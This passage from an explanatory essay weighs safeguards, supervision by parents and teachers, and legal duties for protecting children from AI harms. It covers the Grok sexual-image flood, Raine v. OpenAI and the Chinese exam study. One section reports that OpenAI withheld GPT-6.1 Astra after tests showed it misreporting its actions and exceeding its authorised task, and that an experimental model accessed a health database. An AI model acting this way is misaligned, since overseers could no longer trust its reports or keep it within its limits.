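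Removal suits this kind of knowledge because the facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents. But a model can write an insult without any rare facts, using words it learned from novels and news reports. It also needs to know something about cruelty to recognise a bullying message and respond well to the victim. O'Brien and colleagues examined another group's models, whose developers had removed toxic text, and found that these models did not consistently resist tampering better than ordinary ones. They suggest, as a hypothesis, that removal works for knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a readiness to comply.

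Sexual images are a similar case. Removing nude pictures from the training data should make explicit images harder to produce, but a model can still learn a good deal about bodies from swimwear and medical pictures, and a user can supply a picture of a classmate's face. Whether the classmate agreed to the image matters most, and no training picture contains that information.

### Choosing who gets a model

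AI developers do not rely only on safeguards built into a model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it restricted the model's strongest cyber functions to selected testers. A security researcher and a criminal may type identical requests, but a company that has checked its testers' identities has information that the prompt does not contain. The drawback is that competent defenders who were not selected must work without those functions, perhaps until an open-weight model makes them available to everyone.

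Data removal could make this kind of selection more precise. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that concentrates the knowledge in a small part of the network, so the developer can remove that part from the public version and keep the complete model for vetted customers.

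Later in September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. It had planned to release the model in October, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the company expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. It sometimes described what it had done inaccurately and tended to exceed its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

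The decision shows that a leading developer did not trust further safeguards to make this model ready in time. It also counts against the broad version of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, because an agent that misreports its own actions is unsuitable for almost any job, and OpenAI found the fault by testing the model. This model did not work as intended, whereas their essay was mainly about people who misuse one that does.

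Withholding a model from release protects the public only from its public version. Rai mentions that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database, so an unreleased model can still cause problems outside the company.

### Defences at the point of harm

Because a model often lacks the fact that would show whether a request is harmful, Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences placed where attackers use its output. For phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which organisations have been improving for a couple of decades. A scanner can check the finished message, including the link that the attacker never gave the chatbot.

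Repeating the earlier calculation shows how much the link can help. Suppose one in 1,000 delivered emails is fraudulent, and a scanner detects a fake payment page in half of the fraudulent emails but wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 honest ones (again, invented numbers). The fraction is now 0.5 divided by 0.00001, or 50,000. When the scanner raises an alarm, the odds of fraud rise from 1 to 999 to about 50 to 1, so it can block the message with little risk of stopping an honest one like the gym's. The scanner works equally well whether a person or a model wrote the text. Half the fraudulent emails still get through, because the page is new or the fraudster asks for a phone call instead.

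A site that hosts intimate images can learn about consent from the person in the picture. It can forbid such images without consent and let that person report them. Once a picture is reported, the site can remove it and use its digital fingerprint to block further copies, even if the picture was made with an open-weight model that has no safeguards. But the site can act only after someone uploads the picture, and it never sees one that pupils share in a private chat. Removal comes late for a girl whose classmates have already seen the image, which is a good reason for image generators to keep refusing to make such pictures as well.

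Suppliers of dangerous materials can often act before any harm occurs. A company that makes DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. A chemical supplier can ask why a customer wants a restricted substance delivered to a private address. Suppliers know that a particular buyer is trying to obtain a particular material, whereas a chatbot receives a question about technique that thousands of students also ask. Their checks also catch someone who learned the method from a textbook. The checks fail if another supplier doesn't carry them out, or if the buyer needs only materials with many ordinary uses.

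Software makers can defend against the Firefox attacks by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. AISI likewise treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Safeguards on the closed models can preserve that time, but defenders still have to use it to install updates.

All these defences put work on people who did not build the model, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the burden on the rest of society is great. Any picture or video might now be generated, so looking realistic no longer shows that it is authentic, and everyone who looks at pictures online has to learn other ways to judge them.

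## The case for education and supervision by parents and teachers

Supporters of education and supervision base their case on how well parents and teachers know a child. A chatbot's safeguards have little to go on except what the child types. A parent or teacher can compare her behaviour this week with last month's, explain why an answer is wrong, and decide that she isn't ready for a tool that suits her older brother. Even if a website takes down a faked picture of a pupil, somebody who knows her has to notice that she no longer eats lunch with her friends.

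Most people who make this case still want the safeguards. In *Alcohol Free AI*, Furze, who advises schools on AI, praises the filters and red-teaming behind a chatbot that the Australian state of New South Wales was trying out in 16 schools, but he objects to calling the result safe. He compares this to teaching 15-year-olds to drink responsibly by handing out alcohol-free beer in class, which nobody does. Schools explain the harms of alcohol, the law sets age limits, and nobody pretends that drinking is safe. He also doubts that an education department can keep its own protections working while the company behind the underlying model keeps changing it. Some of his evidence is dated, because the best-protected models now resist familiar jailbreaks much better. His main point still stands, because a chatbot can also mislead a pupil who isn't trying to jailbreak it.

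The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA school tests, is more hopeful about AI in classrooms but agrees that discussing safety in absolute terms is unhelpful. It wants pupils to learn "to think before they prompt", and compares AI with other school equipment. Young children get blunt scissors, and the chemistry lab stays locked until pupils have had some training. Similarly, small children would get a heavily filtered chatbot that never poses as a friend. Teenagers would get more freedom, and help seeing where an answer is uncertain.

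### Five ways to supervise

Supervision can range from a conversation over dinner to software that records a child's searches. Hwb's *Generative AI*, the Welsh government's guide for parents and carers, recommends combining rules, shared use, conversation, monitoring and teaching about risks. Each can prevent problems that the others may miss.

| What the adult does | Example | What it can prevent | Where it falls short |
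|---|---|---|---|
| Sets rules | No chatbots in the bedroom at night | Lost sleep and long private conversations | Someone has to enforce the rule, or the child has to accept it |
| Uses AI with the child | Parent and child check an answer together | Misplaced trust in that answer, and perhaps in later ones | Teenagers do much of their chatting alone |
| Talks about it | Asking what a chatbot is good for and what has felt uncomfortable | A worry that stays secret | The child may not want to tell |
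| Monitors | Reading some chats, with the child's knowledge | A dangerous pattern that nobody notices | The child can switch to another chatbot |
| Teaches AI literacy | Explaining why chatbots make confident mistakes | Belief in a false answer when no adult is there | A pupil can know the risks and still copy her homework |

The main disagreement is about how strict the rules should be. A Mint columnist and Brookings Institution fellow argues that the surest protection is to keep AI away from children altogether. She would put homework back on paper and delay giving children their own screens. But Czopek (2025), who consulted six specialists in adolescent psychiatry and psychology for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that parents are unlikely to keep older children away from chatbots entirely and that trying may backfire. A ban seems much easier to defend for a seven-year-old than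 for a sixteen-year-old whose search engine shows AI answers whether she wants them or not.

The specialists put more weight on conversation. They advise parents to ask directly and without judgment which chatbots a child uses, what she likes about them and whether one has ever told her something false. They also advise parents who intend to look at her messages to tell her in advance. The philosopher Şerife Tekin suggests a point that even young children can grasp: "Feeling understood by a system doesn't mean it understands you."

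### One pupil and two answers

Suppose a fourteen-year-old is writing about Sigmund Freud and has heard in a video, falsely, that he was very afraid of spiders. She asks a chatbot why, it explains the fear fluently, and she puts the explanation in her essay. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes a workshop in which a participant introduced the same false claim and the model carried it into its later replies.

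Her question assumes the fear is real, so the chatbot may be more likely to explain it than to correct her. A filter for harmful content isn't designed to block a sentence about Freud and spiders. Monitoring wouldn't help much either, since a parent who skimmed the conversation would see a girl doing her homework. If her father were using the chatbot with her, he might ask where the claim came from and suggest looking in a biography.

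Her teacher can do something more lasting by showing the class that the mistake was in the question. The pupils could ask whether Freud was afraid of spiders before asking why, and check both answers against a book. A pupil who has learned this can do it again late at night, when nobody is there to help.

Suppose that, the same evening, she asks for a meal plan with very few calories. In the workshop, a model met such a request with a detailed plan that could encourage an eating disorder. A stricter safeguard could refuse more of these requests, but it would do so without her father's knowledge that she has left her dinner for the third night running. AI literacy is less useful here because the plan may contain nothing false. Her father can ask what she has been reading, make it clear that he isn't angry, and take her to a doctor if he is still worried.

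Adults played the users in this workshop, so it shows only that such answers are possible. It cannot show how often pupils receive them.

### What pupils lose when the answers are right

A chatbot that solves a maths problem correctly has done nothing a filter should block, but if the problem was homework, the pupil may have missed the practice it was meant to provide. The most alarming evidence comes from a study of some 27,000 Chinese pupils, which newspapers reported widely in 2026.

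For this study, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils in one county in central China, in the grades that cover roughly ages 12 to 18. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked the pupils when they had started using generative AI. About 80 per cent had started by then, at different times. Strömberg and colleagues compared the change in each new user's marks with the change among pupils who never started:

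effect = (users' marks after − users' marks before) − (non-users' marks after − non-users' marks before)

Students' marks in monthly closed-book exams fell to about 80 within six months of starting to use AI, on a scale where the average mark without AI is 100. Non-users' marks stayed near 100, so the estimated effect was a loss of 20 per cent. Over the same period, users' homework marks rose by 18 per cent, and their time on each assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45.

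The losses of 24 per cent in the high-school entrance exam and 18 per cent in the college entrance exam apply to pupils who had used AI for at least two years. Among all users, most of whom had started more recently, the average loss in each exam was about 7 per cent. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that by June 2025 AI had lowered average monthly exam marks by 9.9 per cent across the whole county, including pupils who did not use AI.

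The pupils who lost most seem to have had a chatbot do their homework. After more than five months, 81 per cent of users were finishing assignments in under 50 minutes, which very few non-users did. They got high marks for homework but low marks in exams. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams. Pupils who reported using AI for an hour a week or less lost about 5 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for those who reported five hours or more.

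These pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else could have both lowered their marks and led them to a chatbot. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of a child whose parents leave to work in another region. Strömberg and colleagues reply that pupils who used AI and those who did not had almost identical marks beforehand, and that only five of the non-users saw their marks fall by as much as 20 per cent over six months. This makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to family troubles. The dates when pupils began using AI are less certain, because pupils reported them from memory or from account records that nobody checked.

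The size of the effect, 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely marks vary), is another reason for caution. The World Bank calls it "extraordinarily large". This is partly because it was measured on averages over seven to nine subjects, which vary less than marks in one subject. By the more common single-subject measure, the effect is about half as large. Users also saved under three hours of homework a week, only 5 or 6 per cent of their study time, which seems small for such an effect. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils outsourced other work as well and learned less in class because they had practised less. This is plausible, though their data do not show it directly. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed and covers only one county, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figure.

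Developers can respond with a tutor that gives hints instead of answers. The Mint columnist reports that OpenAI promises ChatGPT for Teens will guide pupils towards the next step of their homework. In China, however, most of the pupils chose general-purpose chatbots that gave quick answers, even though free or cheap tutoring tools already existed. A company can limit only its own product, but a teacher or parent can ask the pupil to explain her work, whichever product she used.

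### Company and confidences

Pupils may also lose practice in dealing with other people. A chatbot is usually available, patient and inclined to agree. In Alaska Public Media's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots*, the paediatrician Jason Nagata argues that teenagers who spend long hours with one miss chances to develop empathy, read body language and settle disagreements. Each reply may be kind and harmless, so checking replies one at a time would not reveal this problem.

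Surveys show that many teenagers use chatbots for company, but they do not measure how many are worse off for it. The online safety company Aura reports that 42 per cent of adolescents who use chatbots use them for companionship. Aura sells parents tools for monitoring their children, so it has a commercial interest in parents being concerned. In a 2025 survey by the child safety organisation Thorn, 29 per cent of minors said they had asked a chatbot for guidance on a sensitive or intimate subject. Some of them may have had nobody else to ask, and a sensible answer may have helped.

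Psychologists also expect loneliness and chatbot use to affect each other. Jacqueline Nesi of Brown University warns that children who are already lonely or isolated are more vulnerable, and that a chatbot could make those problems worse. A one-time survey can't separate the loneliness that led a child to a chatbot from the loneliness that followed. An adult who has known the child for years has a better chance of doing so, and can also arrange for the child to spend time with a friend.

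*A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, a much-cited Brookings Institution review from January 2026, considers these risks together with the effects on learning. Over about a year, Burns, Winthrop and colleagues reviewed more than 400 articles and studies and drew on over 500 interviews, consultations and other contributions from 50 countries, as well as Delphi panels of 21 education leaders and AI specialists. They conclude that, at present, the risks of generative AI in children's education "overshadow its benefits", largely because the harms can undermine the abilities and relationships a child needs to benefit.

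The study's method favoured finding risks. Burns and colleagues call it a premortem, in which people imagine how a project might fail while there is still time to change it. This is a reasonable way to plan, but it doesn't measure how common the failures are. The National Education Policy Center's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026) summarises a review by the education researcher William Penuel, who found that the study did not systematically weigh its evidence by quality or type. The study's conclusion is therefore best read as a broad expert judgment. The experts do not think the outcome is fixed, and they recommend AI literacy for pupils, teachers and parents, better preparation for teachers, and support for families.

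### What adults notice

Adults can supervise children's use of AI only if they know about it, and many know less than they think. *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers and their parents in autumn 2025. Fifty-four per cent of the teenagers used AI for schoolwork, and many parents were unaware of it.

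Homework marks can make this ignorance worse. Among the Chinese users with above-average homework marks, higher homework marks went with lower exam marks, so a parent who checked only the homework would have been wrongly reassured. A teacher who sees only one subject could also miss the problem. A fall of the size that Strömberg and colleagues found is very rare in a pupil's average across all subjects, but in any single subject it appeared in about 4 per cent of the monthly records of pupils who weren't using AI, so that teacher would have no special reason to suspect a chatbot.

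Strömberg and colleagues therefore advise parents and teachers to monitor the time and effort pupils put into homework instead of their marks, and schools to give more weight to closed-book exams. The advice is easy to follow, and a school could go further by comparing a pupil's results across subjects. But Strömberg and colleagues admit that making pupils spend longer on homework may not restore the learning. The AI users who kept spending as long on homework may have had stricter parents, or they may have known better how to learn with AI. If the difference was in how well they knew how to learn with AI, supervision would achieve little unless pupils were also taught how to do it.

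### Whether it works

Trials offer some support for guidance, though most of it concerns learning. In Turkey, researchers from the Wharton School divided nearly 1,000 high-school pupils into three groups for maths practice. Straight Arrow News' *Is AI helping students learn* reports that pupils with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than pupils with only a textbook, but 17 per cent lower in an exam without AI. Pupils with an AI tutor that gave hints and withheld the answers scored 127 per cent higher than the textbook group in practice and about the same in the exam.

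Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* attributes the better result to conditions and limits guided by teachers. Developers may also deserve some credit, since the limits were part of the software. The tutor's users avoided the loss, but doing much better in practice did not help them in the exam.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a more encouraging result with ordinary AI tools. Undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, and a randomly chosen group had access to AI while they worked. That group later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests without AI, and the advantage remained a week later. AI use therefore doesn't have to damage learning. But these were young adults in a supervised session meant for learning, which is very different from a thirteen-year-old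 finishing homework in her bedroom.

Trials of older teaching software give more direct evidence on adult supervision. Strömberg and colleagues cite a series of trials in rural China between 2010 and 2014, in which computer-assisted lessons often improved results in maths and language. The gains were strong only when staff followed the programme and closely monitored how pupils used it. The same county's exam results fit this pattern. Older pupils lost 17 per cent in monthly exams, compared with 24 per cent for younger ones, and local teachers said that the older pupils had more supervised work and tighter limits on AI. Age could also explain part of the difference.

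None of these studies tested whether family rules, regular conversations or lessons in AI literacy protect children from upsetting or dangerous answers. The clinicians' recommendations are professional judgment, and the Pew figures come from a survey, which can show that parents are unaware of something but not whether telling them would help. The OECD is adding AI literacy to its PISA assessment, which should soon make it possible to compare how well prepared pupils are in different countries, but a country's score won't show whether AI literacy lessons make children safer.

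*The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay about the Chinese study, goes further and rejects the hope that training pupils to use AI well will solve the problem. It points out that even the users who kept up their homework hours gained no clear advantage in exams, and that after five months only four users spent more than 65 minutes on an assignment. This is a good argument against promising that AI literacy will raise marks, but a weaker one against trying to prevent a loss, because users who spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well as non-users. The data don't show whether a lesson would stop a pupil from copying.

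The same essay cites a Stanford analysis in which only about 20 of more than 800 studies of AI in education used methods that could establish cause. According to the National Education Policy Center, a journal also retracted a combined analysis of 51 studies that had claimed large or moderate benefits from ChatGPT.

### The burden on families

The most practical objection to supervision is that children use AI privately and all the time. Aura counted 88 AI platforms among the young people it studied, and parental controls on any one of them generally work only when the child is signed in to a connected account. No parent can read everything, but supporters answer that parents don't have to, because trouble may show in a child's sleep, marks or friendships whichever chatbot the child uses. Parents can also keep devices in shared rooms and out of the bedroom at night.

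These signs are easy to misread, though. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 pupils in a school of 1,000 have a serious problem with a chatbot. If 12 of them withdraw from their friends, and 98 of the other 980 pupils withdraw for ordinary teenage reasons, only about one withdrawn pupil in nine has the problem. A parent who responded to the withdrawal by confiscating the phone would usually be wrong, while one who asked a friendly question would lose little. This is a good reason to follow the clinicians' advice to begin with curiosity and to look for several changes that persist.

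Families also differ in how much time and knowledge they have. A parent who works nights can't sit beside a child doing homework, and one who has never used a chatbot may not know what to ask. Nagata replies that parents need curiosity about their children's lives more than expertise in AI, and Nesi suggests that parent and child look up the risks together. This helps parents who lack knowledge, but not those who lack time. Schools can reach children whose parents have neither, which is a strong argument for teaching AI literacy in class instead of leaving it to parents. Pupils with high marks need help too. In the Chinese study, the third of pupils with the highest earlier marks lost 24 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the lowest third.

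Alaska Public Media reports that psychologists worry about vulnerable adults as well as teenagers, and describes accounts of people who developed delusions after prolonged conversations with chatbots. Most adults have nobody entitled to limit their use or read their messages. They can learn AI literacy, and their friends can notice a change in them, but the rest of the case for education and supervision depends on authority that parents and teachers have only over children. A parent who relies on a chatbot for company may also find it hard to warn a child against doing the same.

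Finally, companies can use advice to parents as an excuse. If a product offers a setting that few families find, its maker can blame the family when something goes wrong. Furze sees a precedent in social media, where governments left companies to regulate themselves and society was slow to accept that addiction was not the users' fault. Nesi also argues that lawmakers and companies share the responsibility. The Mint columnist would keep children away from AI, but even that requires companies to let parents and teachers block it. She points out that neither group can currently switch off the AI assistant in Google's search engine.

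## The case for legal duties on developers and schools

A parent can turn on only the controls that a company has built, and a school can choose only among the products on sale. Supporters of legal duties therefore focus on what companies decide to build. They argue that in many of the worst cases, the company could have used a suitable existing safeguard or added one within days, but nothing required it to. If they are right, a legal duty might have prevented those failures, while better research would not have.

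FAR.AI's comparison of leading models gives some support to the case for legal duties on developers, because some models were far harder to jailbreak than others even though all the developers could read the same published research.

### Why a company might leave a safeguard out

A developer pays for a safeguard in computing power, staff time and customers who leave after a refusal. Much of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers at all, such as a girl whose classmates would otherwise fake a picture of her. American negligence law has a well-known formula for this situation, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Someone who omits a precaution is careless if

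B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million a year and removes a 10 per cent chance of a harm that would cost its victims $100 million (the numbers are invented). P × L is $10 million, which is more than B, so leaving the safeguard out is careless. But if the company expects bad publicity to cost it only $1 million, it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. A law that lets victims recover half their losses adds $5 million to the expected cost of that choice, which makes the safeguard cheaper.

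That assumes victims recover the money. If only one in five does, the added cost falls to $1 million and the company is again better off without the safeguard, so a legal duty changes very little if nobody enforces it.

### Three million pictures from Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes a new editing feature that altered pictures of real people in response to a short written request. Users could make the request to Grok's account on X, which then posted the result publicly.

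Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

Two groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. Conger and colleagues, who work for the New York Times, analysed 525,000 of them with two AI models, one to find pictures of women and the other to identify sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, studied an 11-day period in which Grok made 4.6 million images. It took a random sample of 20,000 and, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot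 Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports, classed 12,995 as sexualised:

4,600,000 × 12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 3 million

The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

If the Center classified the pictures correctly, chance should affect its total by only about 1 per cent. The figure for children depends on far fewer pictures, so the true number could easily be from 19,000 to 28,000. Definitions affect the total more than chance does. The Center included men and children, and counted underwear and swimwear as revealing clothing, while the Times counted only women and called its estimate conservative. Neither method measured consent, so neither total is a count of victims. Even the lower estimate is far larger than the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual material, hosted at its peak.

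The restrictions came in stages. On 3 January, Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported that Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes, though a chatbot's post is a rather doubtful company statement. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people without subscriptions could still use Grok to undress people. The following week X announced that nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

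Grok's separate app and website were another gap. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that users could still make sexual images there in private. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, states that the company blocked images of real people in revealing clothing on the app and website early in the year. But Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

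Images that users had already made were hard to remove. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X. Some images stayed available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts.

Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 10 per cent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. By October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law. It could not investigate the creation of images on the separate Grok service, because the UK's Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots.

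The case is good evidence for the argument about unused safeguards. X reduced the flood with fairly simple measures that it could have taken before launching the feature. Later, after talks with Ofcom, the company (now called SpaceXAI) stopped people with UK internet addresses from making pornographic images on the separate service. It evidently had the means to do this, and it acted in the country whose regulator was pressing it. But X already had duties under the Online Safety Act in January, and they did not prevent the flood. Nine months later, there was still no ruling.

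Legal powers also help outsiders find out what is going wrong. In *Sexualized images on X*, Oliver Marsh of the research group AlgorithmWatch argues that the problem of sexual images made without consent extends well beyond Grok, and writes that X blocked the group's research into it. Ofcom had the legal power to demand information from X and discovered that some accounts could see pornography without an age check, a gap X then closed.

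### Meta's written permission

Meta's own rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, although they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules were in an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable chatbot behaviour, which the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz revealed in August 2025. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, called the passages allowing such conversations erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

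The document is strong evidence for legal duties, although it set limits rather than describing ideal answers and doesn't show how often a chatbot spoke to a child in this way. Better training or filtering would only have made the chatbots follow a bad rule more consistently, but changing the rule took no new research. A duty to show such rules to a regulator might have exposed this one before a journalist did.

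### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Lawsuits can be costly for a company even where no regulator has acted. The best-known suit against a chatbot's developer concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant, and that it gave him information about methods of suicide, discouraged him from letting his family discover his plans, and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules, which originally required ChatGPT to refuse questions about self-harm. They say the company told ChatGPT in May 2024 to stay in such conversations without encouraging self-harm, and removed the subject from its list of disallowed content in February 2025.

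The Raines' lawsuit alleges that OpenAI failed to use a safeguard it already had. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports the suit's claim that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines say that OpenAI had the technology to stop these conversations and used it to block requests for copyrighted material.

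If these figures are accurate, OpenAI's system detected the danger many times, but the company failed to act. The change in the rules is harder to judge, because refusal can be the wrong response to someone in distress. A company might have good reasons to keep the conversation going, and the Raines would have to show that OpenAI did so unsafely.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its response, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The company also argues that the complaint quotes the chats selectively, and says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it gave the court the transcripts under seal. Both sides could be partly right about the conversations,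 since ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows longer.

OpenAI also blames misuse. Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*, reports that the company's terms of use required parental consent for teenagers and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. OpenAI claims protection under Section 230, a US law that generally shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. Courts have not settled whether the law covers text generated by a company's own model.

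The Raines rely partly on strict product liability, under which they must prove that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that OpenAI was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) summarises their argument that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. The Raines also claim negligence, which requires them to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the death.

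No court has decided these questions. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, combined 12 wrongful-death cases and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among the coordinated cases. In a separate federal case over two deaths, a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause the suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling allows the plaintiffs to continue but does not mean their account is true.

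In October, lawyers from Tech Justice Law and their partners filed four more suits, which they expect to join the California proceeding. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). In another, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence, which is a good reason to treat the claims in such complaints as unproven.

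Lawsuits may change products before any verdict. The Raines asked the court to order OpenAI to verify users' ages, provide parental controls and automatically end conversations about methods of self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued. The company may already have been planning them, so the timing suggests but does not prove that the lawsuit prompted the change.

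### States that sue over promises

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of designing flattering, humanlike chatbots to make users dependent on them. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Oregon sued in November, seeking at least $2 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

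A state that sues under consumer law can argue that advertising misled parents, and it does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. That may make these cases easier to win than Raine. But a company can avoid false promises by promising less, which would not make its product safer. The threat of damages under the Oregon suit's negligence claim would give OpenAI a more direct reason to change ChatGPT.

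### What the rules require, and of whom

A lawsuit usually comes after someone has been harmed. Rules can require safeguards in advance, but those now in force or under discussion differ considerably in which companies they cover and what duties they impose.

| Rule | Who has to act | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's product safety standards | Suppliers of AI products to schools | Filters, records and alerts to staff | Official guidance, revised in 2026 |
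| California's companion-chatbot law | Operators of chatbots that offer companionship | A plan for users at risk of suicide, and protections for minors | In force since January 2026 |
| EU ban | Companies that supply or use AI systems | No AI-generated intimate images without consent or child abuse material | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Companies that offer AI companions | Age checks and no companions for minors | US federal proposal |
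| AI LEAD Act | AI developers and companies that deploy AI | Liability for defective AI products | US federal proposal |

England's requirements for schools give the most detail about safeguards. *Generative AI: product safety expectations* (2025), from the Department for Education, tells suppliers to keep filters effective throughout a conversation, adjust them for age and special needs, and protect the product against jailbreaks. The product should record prompts and answers. If a pupil tries to reach harmful content, it should alert staff, explain to the pupil why it blocked the request and suggest where to get help. It should also alert staff when a pupil seems to disclose abuse or another safeguarding concern, so that somebody who knows the child can respond.

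The 2026 revision covers more than filtering and security. *Safeguarding First* (Dave, 2026) lists protections for mental health, for emotional, social and cognitive development, and against manipulation. A filter for forbidden content can easily miss such harms.

Dave, who works for LGfL, a supplier of internet services to schools, warns that most AI tools do not meet the standards and that no government body checks them in advance. He advises schools to block generative AI by default and approve particular tools for particular users. LGfL also sells filtering and monitoring, so it has some commercial interest in this advice. But the lack of advance checks matters because schools in England have legal safeguarding duties, and a head teacher with no technical staff may have to judge whether a supplier's claims are true.

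California's law, SB 243, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to maintain and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law's weak point is that it relies on the operator knowing that a user is a minor, and an operator that never checks ages may not know.

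The EU's ban is part of a package of changes that took effect in July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The ban did not apply until almost a year after the flood of Grok images, so there is little evidence yet about whether it works. The simplest way for companies to comply may be to refuse to generate any intimate images, a policy Narayanan and Kapoor support.

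The federal Take It Down Act deals with part of the same problem after publication. Since May 2026, it has required platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent. Of the two proposals in the table, the GUARD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would keep minors away from AI companions, and the AI LEAD Act would establish in federal law that AI systems are products, which the Raines have to argue in court. For now, states are acting on their own. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, observed on 4 December that the eight attorneys general had not waited for federal AI rules.

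### Demanding more than engineers can deliver

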